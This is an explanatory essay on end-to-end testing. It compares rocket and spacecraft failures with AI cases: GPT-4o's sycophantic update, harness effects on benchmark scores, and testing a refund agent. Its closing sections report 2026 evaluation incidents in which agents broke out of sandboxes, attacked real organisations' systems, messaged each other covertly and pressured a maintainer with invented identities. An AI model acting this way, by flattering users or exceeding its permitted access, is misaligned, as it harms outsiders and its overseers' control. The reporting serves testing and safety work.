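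The vibration occurred because the engines pulsed at close to the natural frequency of the rocket's structure. The engines pulsed at about 5.5 cycles a second, and the structure's natural frequency rose to 5.25 during the flight. A test of an engine alone could measure only the engine's frequency. Flights with ballast might also have missed the problem, because a shorter rocket would have had different natural frequencies. Engineers fixed the problem by putting helium in the oxygen lines to absorb the pulses.

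The first engine shutdown began with a leak in a thin fuel line to the igniter. Engineers put similar lines through higher pressures, flows and vibrations than they expected in flight, and the lines held. They then tested eight lines in a vacuum chamber with liquid hydrogen flowing through them, and all eight broke within 100 seconds. In the earlier tests, done in ordinary air, the cold hydrogen had turned some of the air around the line to liquid, which collected under its metal braid and damped the vibration, protecting the line. A component test in a vacuum could have exposed this fault before launch. Extra flights would not necessarily have done so, because the same type of engine had already worked in space on Apollo 4 and several Saturn IB flights.

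The next engine shut down because of an error at an interface. When the damaged engine failed, the command to close its oxygen valve went to the working engine beside it. Nobody would notice this error on a flight where every engine worked, but deliberately shutting down one engine during a ground test might have revealed it. The shop can use the same kind of fault injection on its refund tool.

NASA tested the repairs on the ground in August 1968 and decided that the third Saturn V could carry a crew. Grau asked for one more complete check of that rocket, and his laboratories found many small errors that the contractors had missed despite their apparent consensus. On 21 December, the rocket carried the three Apollo 8 astronauts towards the Moon without a return of the vibration.

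### The Soviet N1

The N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, had thirty engines in its first stage. According to Amusing Planet's *N1* (2025), no Soviet test stand could hold the complete stage, and schedule pressure discouraged anyone from building one. The thirty engines therefore first fired together at a launch. A test station near Zagorsk did fire the engines of the second, third and fourth stages on the ground, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

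Boris Chertok, a deputy to the rocket's chief designer Sergei Korolev, writes in a memoir published by NASA that the tanks were too large to travel from the factory by rail, ship or air, so workers had to build and assemble them at the launch site. The designers planned to do almost every kind of assembly and test there except firing. According to New Space Economy, the engines also had valves that could not reopen once shut, so engineers could not have test-fired the same thirty engines before launch even with a suitable stand.

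The first N1 rocket took off on 21 February 1969 and failed after 68.7 seconds. The second fell back onto its launch pad and exploded on 3 July. Flights in June 1971 and November 1972 also failed, and the Soviet government cancelled the lunar programme in May 1974, when a fifth rocket was nearly ready.

The N1, like the Saturn V, was an all-up rocket that carried a spacecraft on its first flight, so the two programmes differed less in how they flew than in what they had joined on the ground beforehand. But they also differed in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't show that a test stand made the difference. Siddiqi (2014) writes in *Fighting Each Other* that managerial gridlock, technological limits and economic shortages troubled the N1 from the very beginning. An early Saturn I flew in October 1961, while Korolev was still trying to win a firm Soviet commitment to a Moon landing in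 June 1963, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*. In April 1962, a government decree had restricted the N1 to a draft plan and a cost estimate. The N1's engines were also less reliable than the Saturn V's F-1s, and its first stage had six times as many.

The Soviet programme also missed a useful intermediate step. Korolev's team proposed building a smaller rocket, the N-11, from the second and third stages of the N1, much as the Saturn V's third stage first flew on the Saturn IB. Chertok regrets that the proposal found no support. The N-11 would have tested the upper stages in flight, but not the thirty-engine first stage.

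Firing the N1's first stage on a test stand would probably have exposed some of its ignition and plumbing faults, but not all of its faults. NASA fired the Saturn V's first stage on the ground and still didn't discover the dangerous pogo vibration until Apollo 6, because it depended on the whole rocket in flight.

The American side of the comparison is subject to survivorship bias, since Mueller's order is famous partly because it worked. Two uncrewed flights are also weak evidence that the order was safe, because a rocket with an even chance of being lost on each flight would get through both one time in four. None of the Saturn V's thirteen launches ended in the loss of the rocket, which shows that it was reliable but not how much of that reliability came from the order of testing. NASA's own forecasts were no better guide. According to Bilstein's history, NASA officials expected half of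 the ten Saturn I rockets to fail, and none did.

### The GPT-4o update

Developers of AI models combine changes as well as components. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

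OpenAI often tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. It says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

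The suspected cause is in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

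Changes can combine badly in this way even if their effects simply add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two, so tests of every single change and every pair would pass. With all three changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. A team should therefore record the size of the lead as well as which answer wins, because the drop from 1 to 0.6 would have been a warning after the first change.

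Unlike the builders of the N1, OpenAI tested the combination before release. The model generally did well on offline tests, which run it on prepared questions, but none of the offline tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, a comparison with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training, so it could not easily reveal that users were rewarding flattery. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

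OpenAI launched the model because the numbers were favourable, despite a vague warning from experts. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that launching was the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

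Adding the changes one at a time would not have helped much without a measure of sycophancy, since each step would have passed the same tests. It would also have required a lot of extra training. The shop can disconnect its retrieval component in minutes, but a developer can cleanly remove a reward signal's influence only by training the model again without it. For ten changes, leaving out each one in turn would take ten more training runs, and trying every combination would take 1,024.

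OpenAI's explanation is also less certain than NASA's for Apollo 6. NASA's engineers reproduced the broken fuel line in all eight attempts. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without each change to see which ones mattered. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

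## Two spacecraft programmes that left out a test of the whole

OpenAI tested its combined changes but did not measure the fault they caused. Before the first flight, neither the team behind the Ariane 5 rocket nor the team behind Boeing's Starliner capsule ran a test that could have revealed its fault. Both teams would have recognised the faults at once, because the rocket veered off course and the capsule missed an engine burn.

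### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the findings of the Inquiry Board, which Lions chaired.

The rocket relied on two inertial units, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure where it was pointing and how it was moving. The units had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran on standby. Engineers had taken the design almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

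The software included an alignment routine that worked out, before launch, which way was down and which way was north. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could restart the countdown after a last-second hold without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they preferred not to change software that worked.

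The failure unfolded in five steps:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The alignment routine calculated a value related to that speed, called the horizontal bias, which rose much higher than its designers had expected.
2. The routine converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion produced an error.
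3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down 36.7 seconds after the start of main engine ignition, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
4. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
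5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The alignment routine would have stopped about ten seconds later. Engineers had written the shutdown rule for random hardware faults. Here, a software fault common to both units triggered the rule, and both shut down even though their hardware was working.

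Engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

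### A complete flight with simulated units

Ariane's engineers simulated complete flights on the ground many times. The simulations were closed-loop, meaning the main computer's commands changed the simulated flight and so the next sensor readings. They covered the planned trajectory, disturbed trajectories and equipment failures. They used much of the real equipment, but specially written software replaced both inertial units. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the simulations did not take the alignment routine into account. Engineers used the real units only in open-loop tests, which checked electrical connections and basic communication.

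The original plan was to put the real units in the loop and feed them simulated sensor signals. In 1992 the project dropped this plan for four reasons:

- Engineers considered the units fully qualified by their own tests.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate failures of a unit only with a model of it.
- The units worked in cycles of one millisecond and the simulator in cycles of six, which made it harder to connect them.

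The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision risky. It would have preferred a less accurate simulation that included the real units, because engineers could demonstrate the guidance's precision separately, by analysis and computer simulation. The first reason was the weakest because, although the units had passed severe environmental tests, nobody had run one through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The system tests therefore relied on component tests that had never covered the flight conditions.

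The Board concluded that engineers could have detected the failure if the system simulations had included the real units. Simulations run after the accident with the units' software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. The Board also found that a test of one unit alone would have exposed the fault, if testers had mounted it on a turntable and fed it the accelerometer signals predicted for the flight. Ariane 501 therefore supports better component tests as much as end-to-end tests, though either kind would have needed the real software and trajectory.

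The Board's second recommendation was to build a test facility with "as much real equipment as technically feasible", feed it realistic data and run complete closed-loop tests. It also called for a complete simulation before every mission. The European Space Agency (ESA) also promised to make the tests of equipment, stages and the whole system deliberately overlap. For flight 501, each level of testing was meant to check what the previous level could not, which saves work but leaves a gap whenever engineers misjudge what the previous level covered.

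### Starliner's clock and its thruster map

Boeing built Starliner to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It first flew, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. An Atlas V rocket released it just short of orbit, as planned, and Starliner was supposed to fire its own engines soon afterwards to reach orbit.

Starliner timed that burn by a clock it set from the rocket's. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct time during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown. A coding error made Starliner copy the time before the terminal count, so its clock was off by about 11 hours and it missed the burn. A long and inefficient burn later put it in a stable orbit, but it could not go on to the station and landed after two days.

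According to NASASpaceflight (2020), Boeing had followed a common industry practice of dividing long software tests into segments. One segment covered the countdown and launch and stopped just after Starliner separated from the rocket. The next ran from there through the burn. The first ended before the wrong time could matter. The second presumably started with a correct clock, since testers who begin in the middle of a mission have to set the starting conditions themselves. Tests could miss a fault in the refund agent in the same way if the shop tested conversations up to the approver's decision and then tested payments using approvals that a programmer had typed in.

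John Mulholland, who managed the Starliner programme at Boeing, defended testing the flight in segments. In *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*, Weitering (2020) quotes him as saying that a single run from launch to docking would take more than 25 hours, and that his team had considered the separate tests "adequate and comprehensive". He denied that anyone had knowingly taken shortcuts. But the length of a full run doesn't explain why the first segment stopped where it did. Mulholland told SpaceNews that extending a joint test with the rocket's maker through the first burn, the next important use of the clock, would have revealed the error.

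The second software error concerned the service module, the section that holds Starliner's main propulsion and separates from the crew module before re-entry. The service module needs one map of its thrusters and valves while it is attached to the crew module and another after separation, when its thrusters steer the service module alone. Mulholland said that the interface documents for the propulsion controller listed only the first map. With the wrong map, the service module could have hit the crew module after separation.

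Boeing missed this error because it had sent the real controller to an engine firing test and used an emulator, software that imitates the controller, in its place. The emulator did not show that the second map was missing. In NASASpaceflight's slightly different account, the emulator came from other Boeing programmes and nobody had updated it for Starliner.

The clock error prompted engineers to check other phases of the flight, and they might not have found the second error otherwise. They repeated the test with the right hardware while Starliner was in orbit and sent up corrected software about three hours before landing.

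NASASpaceflight writes that a complete end-to-end test would have caught both errors. This seems right for the clock error, but a full mission run with the same emulator could have missed the thruster map error. According to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*, the reviewers' most notable recommendation was an end-to-end test before each flight, using as much flight hardware as possible. NASA also asked for emulators similar enough to the real spacecraft to reveal faults. Boeing agreed to test the mission in two long parts, from launch to docking and from undocking to landing.

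### Thrusters that failed with a crew on board

The 2019 review made 80 recommendations. By the count in NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), 21 concerned testing and simulation and only seven concerned hardware changes and recording knowledge, but the next serious problems were in the hardware.

Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As it approached the station, five of the service module's 28 small control thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of them, and Starliner docked. Seven of the service module's eight helium manifolds, which supply the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters, also leaked. NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty. On the way down, a thruster on the crew module failed too, leaving one working thruster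 for that axis of control.

In February 2026 NASA released an investigation that blamed hardware failures, gaps in qualification (testing to show that a part can withstand the conditions of its mission), poor leadership and a breakdown in culture. Some of the faults look like straightforward failures of component testing. For example, some of the helium seals were the wrong size, and the seals degraded when exposed to vapour from the oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn. A test of the seals alone could have shown the degradation if it had included the vapour and lasted long enough.

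The service module's thrusters most probably failed because of heat, which partly vaporised the oxidiser and made a Teflon plug in each valve bulge into the flow. The heat came from the sun, from repeated firing and from larger engines nearby. New Space Economy reports that the original tests fired the thrusters in isolation, without heat from those engines, and cooled them artificially between runs to save time. The tests therefore did not reproduce the heat that probably caused the failure.

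Tests of a single thruster could reproduce much of the problem once they were realistic enough. In summer 2024, engineers put a new thruster through more than 1,000 pulses that imitated the trip to the station, followed by five simulated returns of 500 pulses each. Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024) says they then added longer and more frequent pulses to get closer to the heat in flight. Ground tests at NASA's White Sands site reproduced the bulging plug, according to New Space Economy. To choose the right temperatures, however, the testers had to know how hot a thruster would get inside the assembled spacecraft. The investigators traced the thruster problem to poor systems engineering and integration at Boeing, which had let the thrusters operate outside the range they were qualified for.

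The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' finding that tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the heat might exceed the qualification limits. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. These flights were end-to-end tests in the real environment, and they exposed the fault, but nobody diagnosed it correctly. In 2020 Boeing attributed the overheating signals from the first flight to the long burn that the clock error had forced, and called them false positives. Starliner also recorded engine pressure too slowly to capture many of the short pulses, and engineers mistook real damage for faulty sensors.

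NASA accepted the thruster risk and launched the crew without resolving it. According to Aerospace America, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said that earlier investigations had often stopped before reaching the cause. A better test alone would not have corrected the decision to launch. But the 2024 flight shows that completing a whole mission cannot make up for weak component tests, because a mission that ends safely may still leave engineers with symptoms they can't explain.

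By September 2026, NASA had attributed the thruster problem to the heat and to features of the thrusters' design. The next flight, due in January 2027 (Emily B, 2026, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*), will carry no crew and will test changes that keep the service module cooler. Boeing plans to complete a further change to the thruster valves only after that flight, so the flight will not test the valve design that astronauts are due to use in 2028, which will need separate evidence.

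### The hindsight objection

Mulholland said it was "very easy to see what we should have done" once Boeing knew about the error. After any accident, someone can describe a test that would have caught it. An end-to-end run also covers very little of what a system can do. If software makes only twenty independent yes-or-no choices during a mission, it has more than a million possible paths (2²⁰), and each run follows one. Engineers who spend a day on a full run could have spent it on hundreds of short tests of unusual situations.

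The answer depends partly on where the faults lay. The *nominal path* is the sequence of events in a mission that goes to plan.

| Fault | On the nominal path? | Would one full run on the ground have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane's number overflow, 1996 | Yes | Yes, with the real inertial software and trajectory |
| Starliner's clock, 2019 | Yes | Yes, if it ran from the countdown through the burn |
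| Starliner's thruster map, 2019 | Yes | Only with the real controller or a faithful emulator |
| Starliner's radio interference, 2019 | Probably | Unlikely, because a laboratory would lack the interference |
| Service module thrusters, 2024 | Yes | Only with real firings at the temperatures of flight |
| Helium leaks, 2024 | Yes | Only after long exposure to oxidiser vapour |
| Crew module thruster, 2024 | Yes | Only after the corrosion suspected as the cause had formed |
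| Too few back-ups for the burn that brings Starliner home | No | No, because other parts would have to fail first |

Seven of the eight faults were at least probably on the nominal path. The eighth, the shortage of back-ups, was found before the 2024 launch without any failure in flight. Flights mainly reveal faults on the paths they take, so this sample doesn't show that most spacecraft faults are on the nominal path. It also leaves out every programme that tested in segments and flew without trouble, and there may be many of these if the practice was as common as NASASpaceflight suggests.

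But the case for a nominal run doesn't depend on hindsight, because Boeing knew before the launch that Starliner would have to perform its first burn on every mission. Suppose one fault would spoil every flight and another would spoil one flight in 1,000. A single faithful run is certain to reveal the first and has a 0.1% chance of revealing the second. It is therefore a good way to find the faults that would do damage most often, though a poor way to search for rare ones.

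An end-to-end test can also be cheap compared with a failed flight. Boeing budgeted $410 million to repeat the 2019 mission and make repairs, according to AVweb's *Boeing ‘Almost Lost’ Starliner to Software Glitches*. If a full test had cost $1 million in staff and computer time (an invented figure), it would have been worth running if it had more than a one in 410 chance of avoiding that bill.

The objection is stronger for the thruster map. The firing test that took the controller away was also useful, and before the flight nobody knew that the emulator lacked anything important. A general demand for more end-to-end testing would not have led Boeing to keep that controller in the laboratory. A rule that testers must check every stand-in against the real part, as the shop does with its substitute payment system, might have done so without anyone having to guess where the fault was.

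Ariane's engineers simulated many cases, including disturbed trajectories and failed equipment, but every simulation used the same substitute for the inertial units, so running more of them would not have helped. One simulation of an ordinary flight with the real units in the loop could have revealed the fault. Simulating a normal mission would not have revealed Starliner's missing back-ups, even with a perfect copy of the spacecraft, because a normal mission does not need them. To find that fault, engineers had to work out what would happen after each combination of failures, or use fault injection.

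## Building an end-to-end test for an AI system

Ariane's engineers would have needed better test electronics to put the real inertial units through a simulated flight. The shop can run its refund agent through a complete case in minutes and repeat it hundreds of times overnight. For an AI system, the harder problems are making the test resemble the real shop and keeping the agent from sending real money or messages during the test.

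### Tasks, surroundings and scores

A complete task begins with the customer's first message and ends when the ledger, the order record and her inbox have stopped changing. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to start from the possible harms, asking what the system can do, which safeguards it has and what happens if they fail. Evaluators can then map the categories of cases and choose some from each. The shop might list four reasons for a claim (damaged, lost, late or unwanted goods), two sizes of refund (below and above the $100 limit) and three kinds of customer (clear, confused and dishonest). That makes 24 combinations, or 240 tasks with ten cases of each. Singapore AISI recommends a small sample first, so the shop could begin with one case per combination and fix the obvious faults before running the rest.

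Each task needs a starting state as well as a message. For the customer with the split boots, this state includes an $89 order delivered twelve days ago, a ledger with no earlier refund, the policy in force and anything in the agent's memory about her. The tester restores it before every run, because a refund issued in one run would otherwise still be in the ledger at the start of the next.

The test environment should match the deployed one. Singapore AISI tells evaluators to access the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, and to reproduce faithfully what each tool returns. The system should also have the same permissions as in deployment. If an agent can't issue refunds in the test, the test won't show whether it would issue them wrongly. An agent tested under an administrator's account won't encounter the errors its real, more limited account would produce.

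Huo and colleagues observe that end-to-end tests are hard to tell from integration tests when part of the application is not yet in place. A simple remedy is to list every stand-in next to the result, for example "simulated customers, the payment company's test service, everything else as deployed." Boeing's engineers might have asked more questions about the thruster map if their results had listed an "emulated propulsion controller."

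As in τ-bench, the most important score compares the final state with the correct one. The tester should compare the whole database before and after the run, because the agent may refund the boots correctly but also cancel another order. The tester should separately check the agent's reply against the ledger. Singapore AISI likewise recommends measuring whether an agent did what it claims.

An agent can reach the correct final state through a bad trajectory. Badagi and colleagues count a right answer reached by wrong reasoning as a false positive. If the agent refunds the boots without opening the policy, it is right only by luck, and it will also refund a pair bought two years ago. How strictly to score the trajectory depends on the agent. Singapore AISI suggests checking the exact sequence of tool calls when the workflow is fixed, but only milestones when an agent may reach the goal by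 several paths. The shop could require the agent to read the policy before any money moves and to get approval above $100, but not require it to look up the order first.

The tester also needs to decide what counts as good enough. Singapore AISI describes two kinds of threshold. Some failures, such as a $400 refund without approval, are unacceptable whatever the average score, and the shop must fix the cause and test again. For everything else, a comparison may be more meaningful than a fixed number. An agent that handles 92% of cases correctly looks poor against a target of 95%, but good if the shop's own clerks manage 88% on the same cases. The comparison should also include cost. If a run costs 40 cents and 80% of runs succeed, each success costs an average of 50 cents, not counting the cost of fixing the failures.

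When a run fails, the tester looks in the log for the first step that a competent clerk would not have taken. This can be slow. Huo and colleagues describe a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50, and report that even the best models are only modestly accurate at finding where a failure began. Once the tester suspects a step, swapping one component and replaying the case, as described earlier, can confirm which part is at fault.

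### Eight runs in a row

Suppose the agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its runs are independent. The success rates of the runs then multiply, like those of the steps in a task, and the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

The agent therefore completes eight runs without a failure only 43% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it would need to succeed on about 98.7% of single runs.

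The same agent has a 99.999999% chance of succeeding *at least once* in eight runs (1 − 0.1⁸). That figure is useful to a programmer who asks for eight drafts of a program, tests them all and keeps one that works. It doesn't help the shop, because every refund takes effect. Anyone who reads that an agent "succeeded within eight attempts" should check which of the two figures is meant.

The 43% figure applies if every task has a 90% success rate. As long as the runs are independent, this is the lowest possible figure for an average success rate of 90%, and it is higher when success rates vary between tasks. For example, if half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time, the agent succeeds in all eight runs of a task 58% of the time, averaged over the tasks. If nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails, the figure is 90%.

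How the failures are spread across tasks matters more to the shop than the average. If the agent always fails on lost parcels, the shop can send those cases to a clerk. If it fails on one case in ten at random, the shop can't tell in advance which customers need help. Running each of the 240 tasks eight times, for a total of 1,920 runs, is usually enough to distinguish these situations, while running each task once is not.

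Repeating a test several times in one night measures only the randomness of one version of the model. Badagi and colleagues warn that a company that hosts a model may update it without notice, so scores can change even when the shop has changed nothing. The shop should therefore record the model version and date of every run, and spread some of the repeats over several weeks.

### What the harness adds

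Changing the harness can affect a score as much as changing the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores better by using fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, calls these the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by *compaction*, which replaces old material with a summary.

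The two headline scores also come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at all six settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
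| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Standard harness, reasoning effort appears to have a very large effect on scores, and oddly, no reasoning scores higher than a little reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores are within about three points of each other. A team that studied reasoning effort on only one harness would reach the wrong conclusion about the other. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, by 34% to 60%.

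OpenAI found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own later results with Astra are consistent with this result.

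Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, the gain between models was still large, but it was about 55 points rather than 92.

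### Testing the model alone

Despite these results, ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness so that it can compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. If each company used its own harness, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from better software around it. A shop choosing a model for its own harness needs a comparison made under the same conditions.

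A common harness may still suit one company's model better than another's, even if its interface is plain. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that standard settings keep comparisons fair. It also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked some features. Even the Standard harness tests the model together with some software, because the model needs software to pass it the game and return its moves.

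Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, that isolating the model will become increasingly impractical. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may not separate cleanly. Even when they can be separated, a score for the bare model would not represent the system that people use. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and consider tests of real work essential before any release.

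They also acknowledge that such tests have drawbacks. Scoring the whole system makes a model look more intelligent when its harness improves, much as a calculator would make a person look cleverer. Tools can also change what a question measures. If a system can search the internet, a question about a historical event no longer tests its memory.

The shop can use scores from a common harness to choose three or four candidate models, since it can't build a full agent around every model on the market. It then has to test each candidate in its own harness, because its customers won't be using ARC Prize's harness or OpenAI's. The ranking may change in that test. ARC Prize now publishes both of its results with labels, so readers can pick the one that fits their question.

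A harness also affects how safely an agent behaves. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during a cybersecurity test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. The model in the incident had run without them.

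### Tests that reached real systems

A test can do more real damage as it more closely resembles real use. In the summer of 2026, two developers and a government institute found that agents they were testing had acted against outsiders. All three were running cybersecurity tests, in which an agent tries to break into a target, often to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. They had switched off many of the safeguards that protect released products so they could measure the most the models could do.

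OpenAI ran its tests in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers, without giving the agents internet access, and it intended most agents to work separately. From May onwards, agents in training runs nevertheless exchanged messages and reached the internet. In July, agents in a cybersecurity test entered parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as an application on the cloud platform Modal and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

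*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. The tests used fictional targets in an environment supplied by an outside firm, Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, where Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident dated from April.

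The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they would have what a human attacker has. Its sandboxes separated the agents only from the institute's other systems, and that separation held. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates AISI's account to 4 August.

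Isolation failed in a different way in each case. OpenAI's sandbox had been tested and validated as a component, but it failed once capable agents were inside it and found weaknesses that nobody knew about. At Anthropic, the fault was at an interface where responsibility passed between two companies. AISI's sandbox worked as designed, but the design protected only the institute, leaving the public exposed.

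OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all changed how they isolate tests. OpenAI built stronger barriers between its workloads and the internet, so that compromising one service should not be enough to get online. It also paused some training runs. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had resumed external tests with new safeguards after several weeks. Anthropic also promised stricter checks on the firms that supply its test environments. AISI is adding detailed controls over what agents can reach on the network, and now requires testers to justify internet access.

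### Impossible tasks and late alarms

The tests gave some agents tasks they could not solve by permitted means. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in its test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board during the incident. Some imbalance is natural, since an agent that has solved its task has less reason to ask for help. AISI found a similar pattern, in which faulty instructions led some agents to believe no permitted solution existed. But it also saw agents overstep when they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks don't explain all of the behaviour.

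OpenAI now trains its models with graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes adding to its pre-release tests a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution. The shop can easily do something similar. Some of its 240 tasks should be claims that the policy doesn't cover and the agent has no authority to settle, and the agent should pass them only if it hands them over to a person.

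Anthropic's two accounts of the incidents differ in emphasis. In July, it considered them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). In its later assessment, it acknowledged that audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The difference matters because better isolation fixes an operational failure but not a fault in the model.

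False instructions misled all the models, but the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that the targets were real in all four of its runs but continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents in different scenarios, not a controlled comparison.

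Someone reading only the scores would have seen ordinary passes. Many of OpenAI's agents already had the correct flag, sometimes for days, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader also checked how they had found it. It didn't, so the attack didn't raise their scores. Only the trajectories showed what the agents were doing, and a tester has to read them during the test to prevent harm.

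None of the three organisations did so at the time. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic found its earliest incident after about three months, and only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a follow-up letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. At OpenAI, one team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand their significance.

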